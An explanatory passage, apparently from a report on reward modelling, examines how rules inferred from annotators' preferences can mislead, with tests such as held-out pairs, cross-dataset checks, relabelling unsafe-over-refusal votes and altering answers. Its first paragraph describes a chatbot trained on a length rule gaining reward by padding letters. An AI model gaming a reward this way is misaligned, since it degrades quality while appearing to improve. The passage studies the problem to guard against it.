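Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature that doesn't cause people's choices. Suppose annotators choose between letters to landlords purely by which one includes the facts the landlord needs, and the better letter happens to be longer in 80% of pairs. The rule "prefer the longer letter" will then predict 80% of their choices, on old pairs and new ones, though no annotator cares about length. The rule is harmless if a developer only uses it to predict choices. But if the developer trains a chatbot on it, the chatbot can score higher by padding its letters, and longer letters will no longer tend to be better.

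Annotators may not always have a stable reason for their choice that a model could recover. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), when answers have both strengths and weaknesses, annotators form a judgement from whichever quality stands out at the time. The criteria often conflict on these pairs, so a rule derived from them may reflect what happened to catch the annotators' attention.

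Testing on held-out pairs catches rules that fitted the original pairs by luck, but not the length rule, because length predicts choices in both sets for the same reason. Pairs from a different source are a harder test. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raised an answer's chances on Reddit and LMArena but lowered them in HH-RLHF, so a rule about jokes derived from Reddit would fail on HH-RLHF. That failure wouldn't prove the rule wrong for Reddit, since people may want jokes there but not from an assistant.

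Expert review can catch a rule that predicts people's choices well but shouldn't count, such as the one against refusals. The researchers tested this by reversing up to 1,000 LMArena labels in which people had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its other scores held steady. Someone had to judge that those votes were wrong, because the labels didn't mark them as mistakes.

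Reviewers' ratings are less useful for finding out why annotators chose as they did. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 predictive features and rated all of them interpretable and 41 helpful, but a feature can be both without having influenced an annotator's choice. Annotators' own explanations are more direct evidence. In 5,000 Community Alignment pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features that the method had detected in that pair. However, 33.3% matched at least one of four features that it had not detected, so a match can easily happen by chance. Annotators can also misreport their reasons.

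A developer can directly test what causes annotators' preferences by altering an answer, for example by removing the claim about rent from Letter B. To test the length rule, the developer could pad the shorter landlord letter without adding facts and show the pair to new annotators. If their choices stayed the same, the rule would be wrong. If they chose the padded letter more often, they would be rewarding length, as the lawyers who judged lengthened documents seem to have done, and the owner would have to decide whether to allow it.

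For the sustainability rule, a developer could delete the sentence about sustainability from some of the losing answers. If those answers start to win, the sentence was losing them votes. Adding a similar sentence to answers about cutting household emissions would show whether annotators object to the subject itself or only to hearing about it when they asked for something else.
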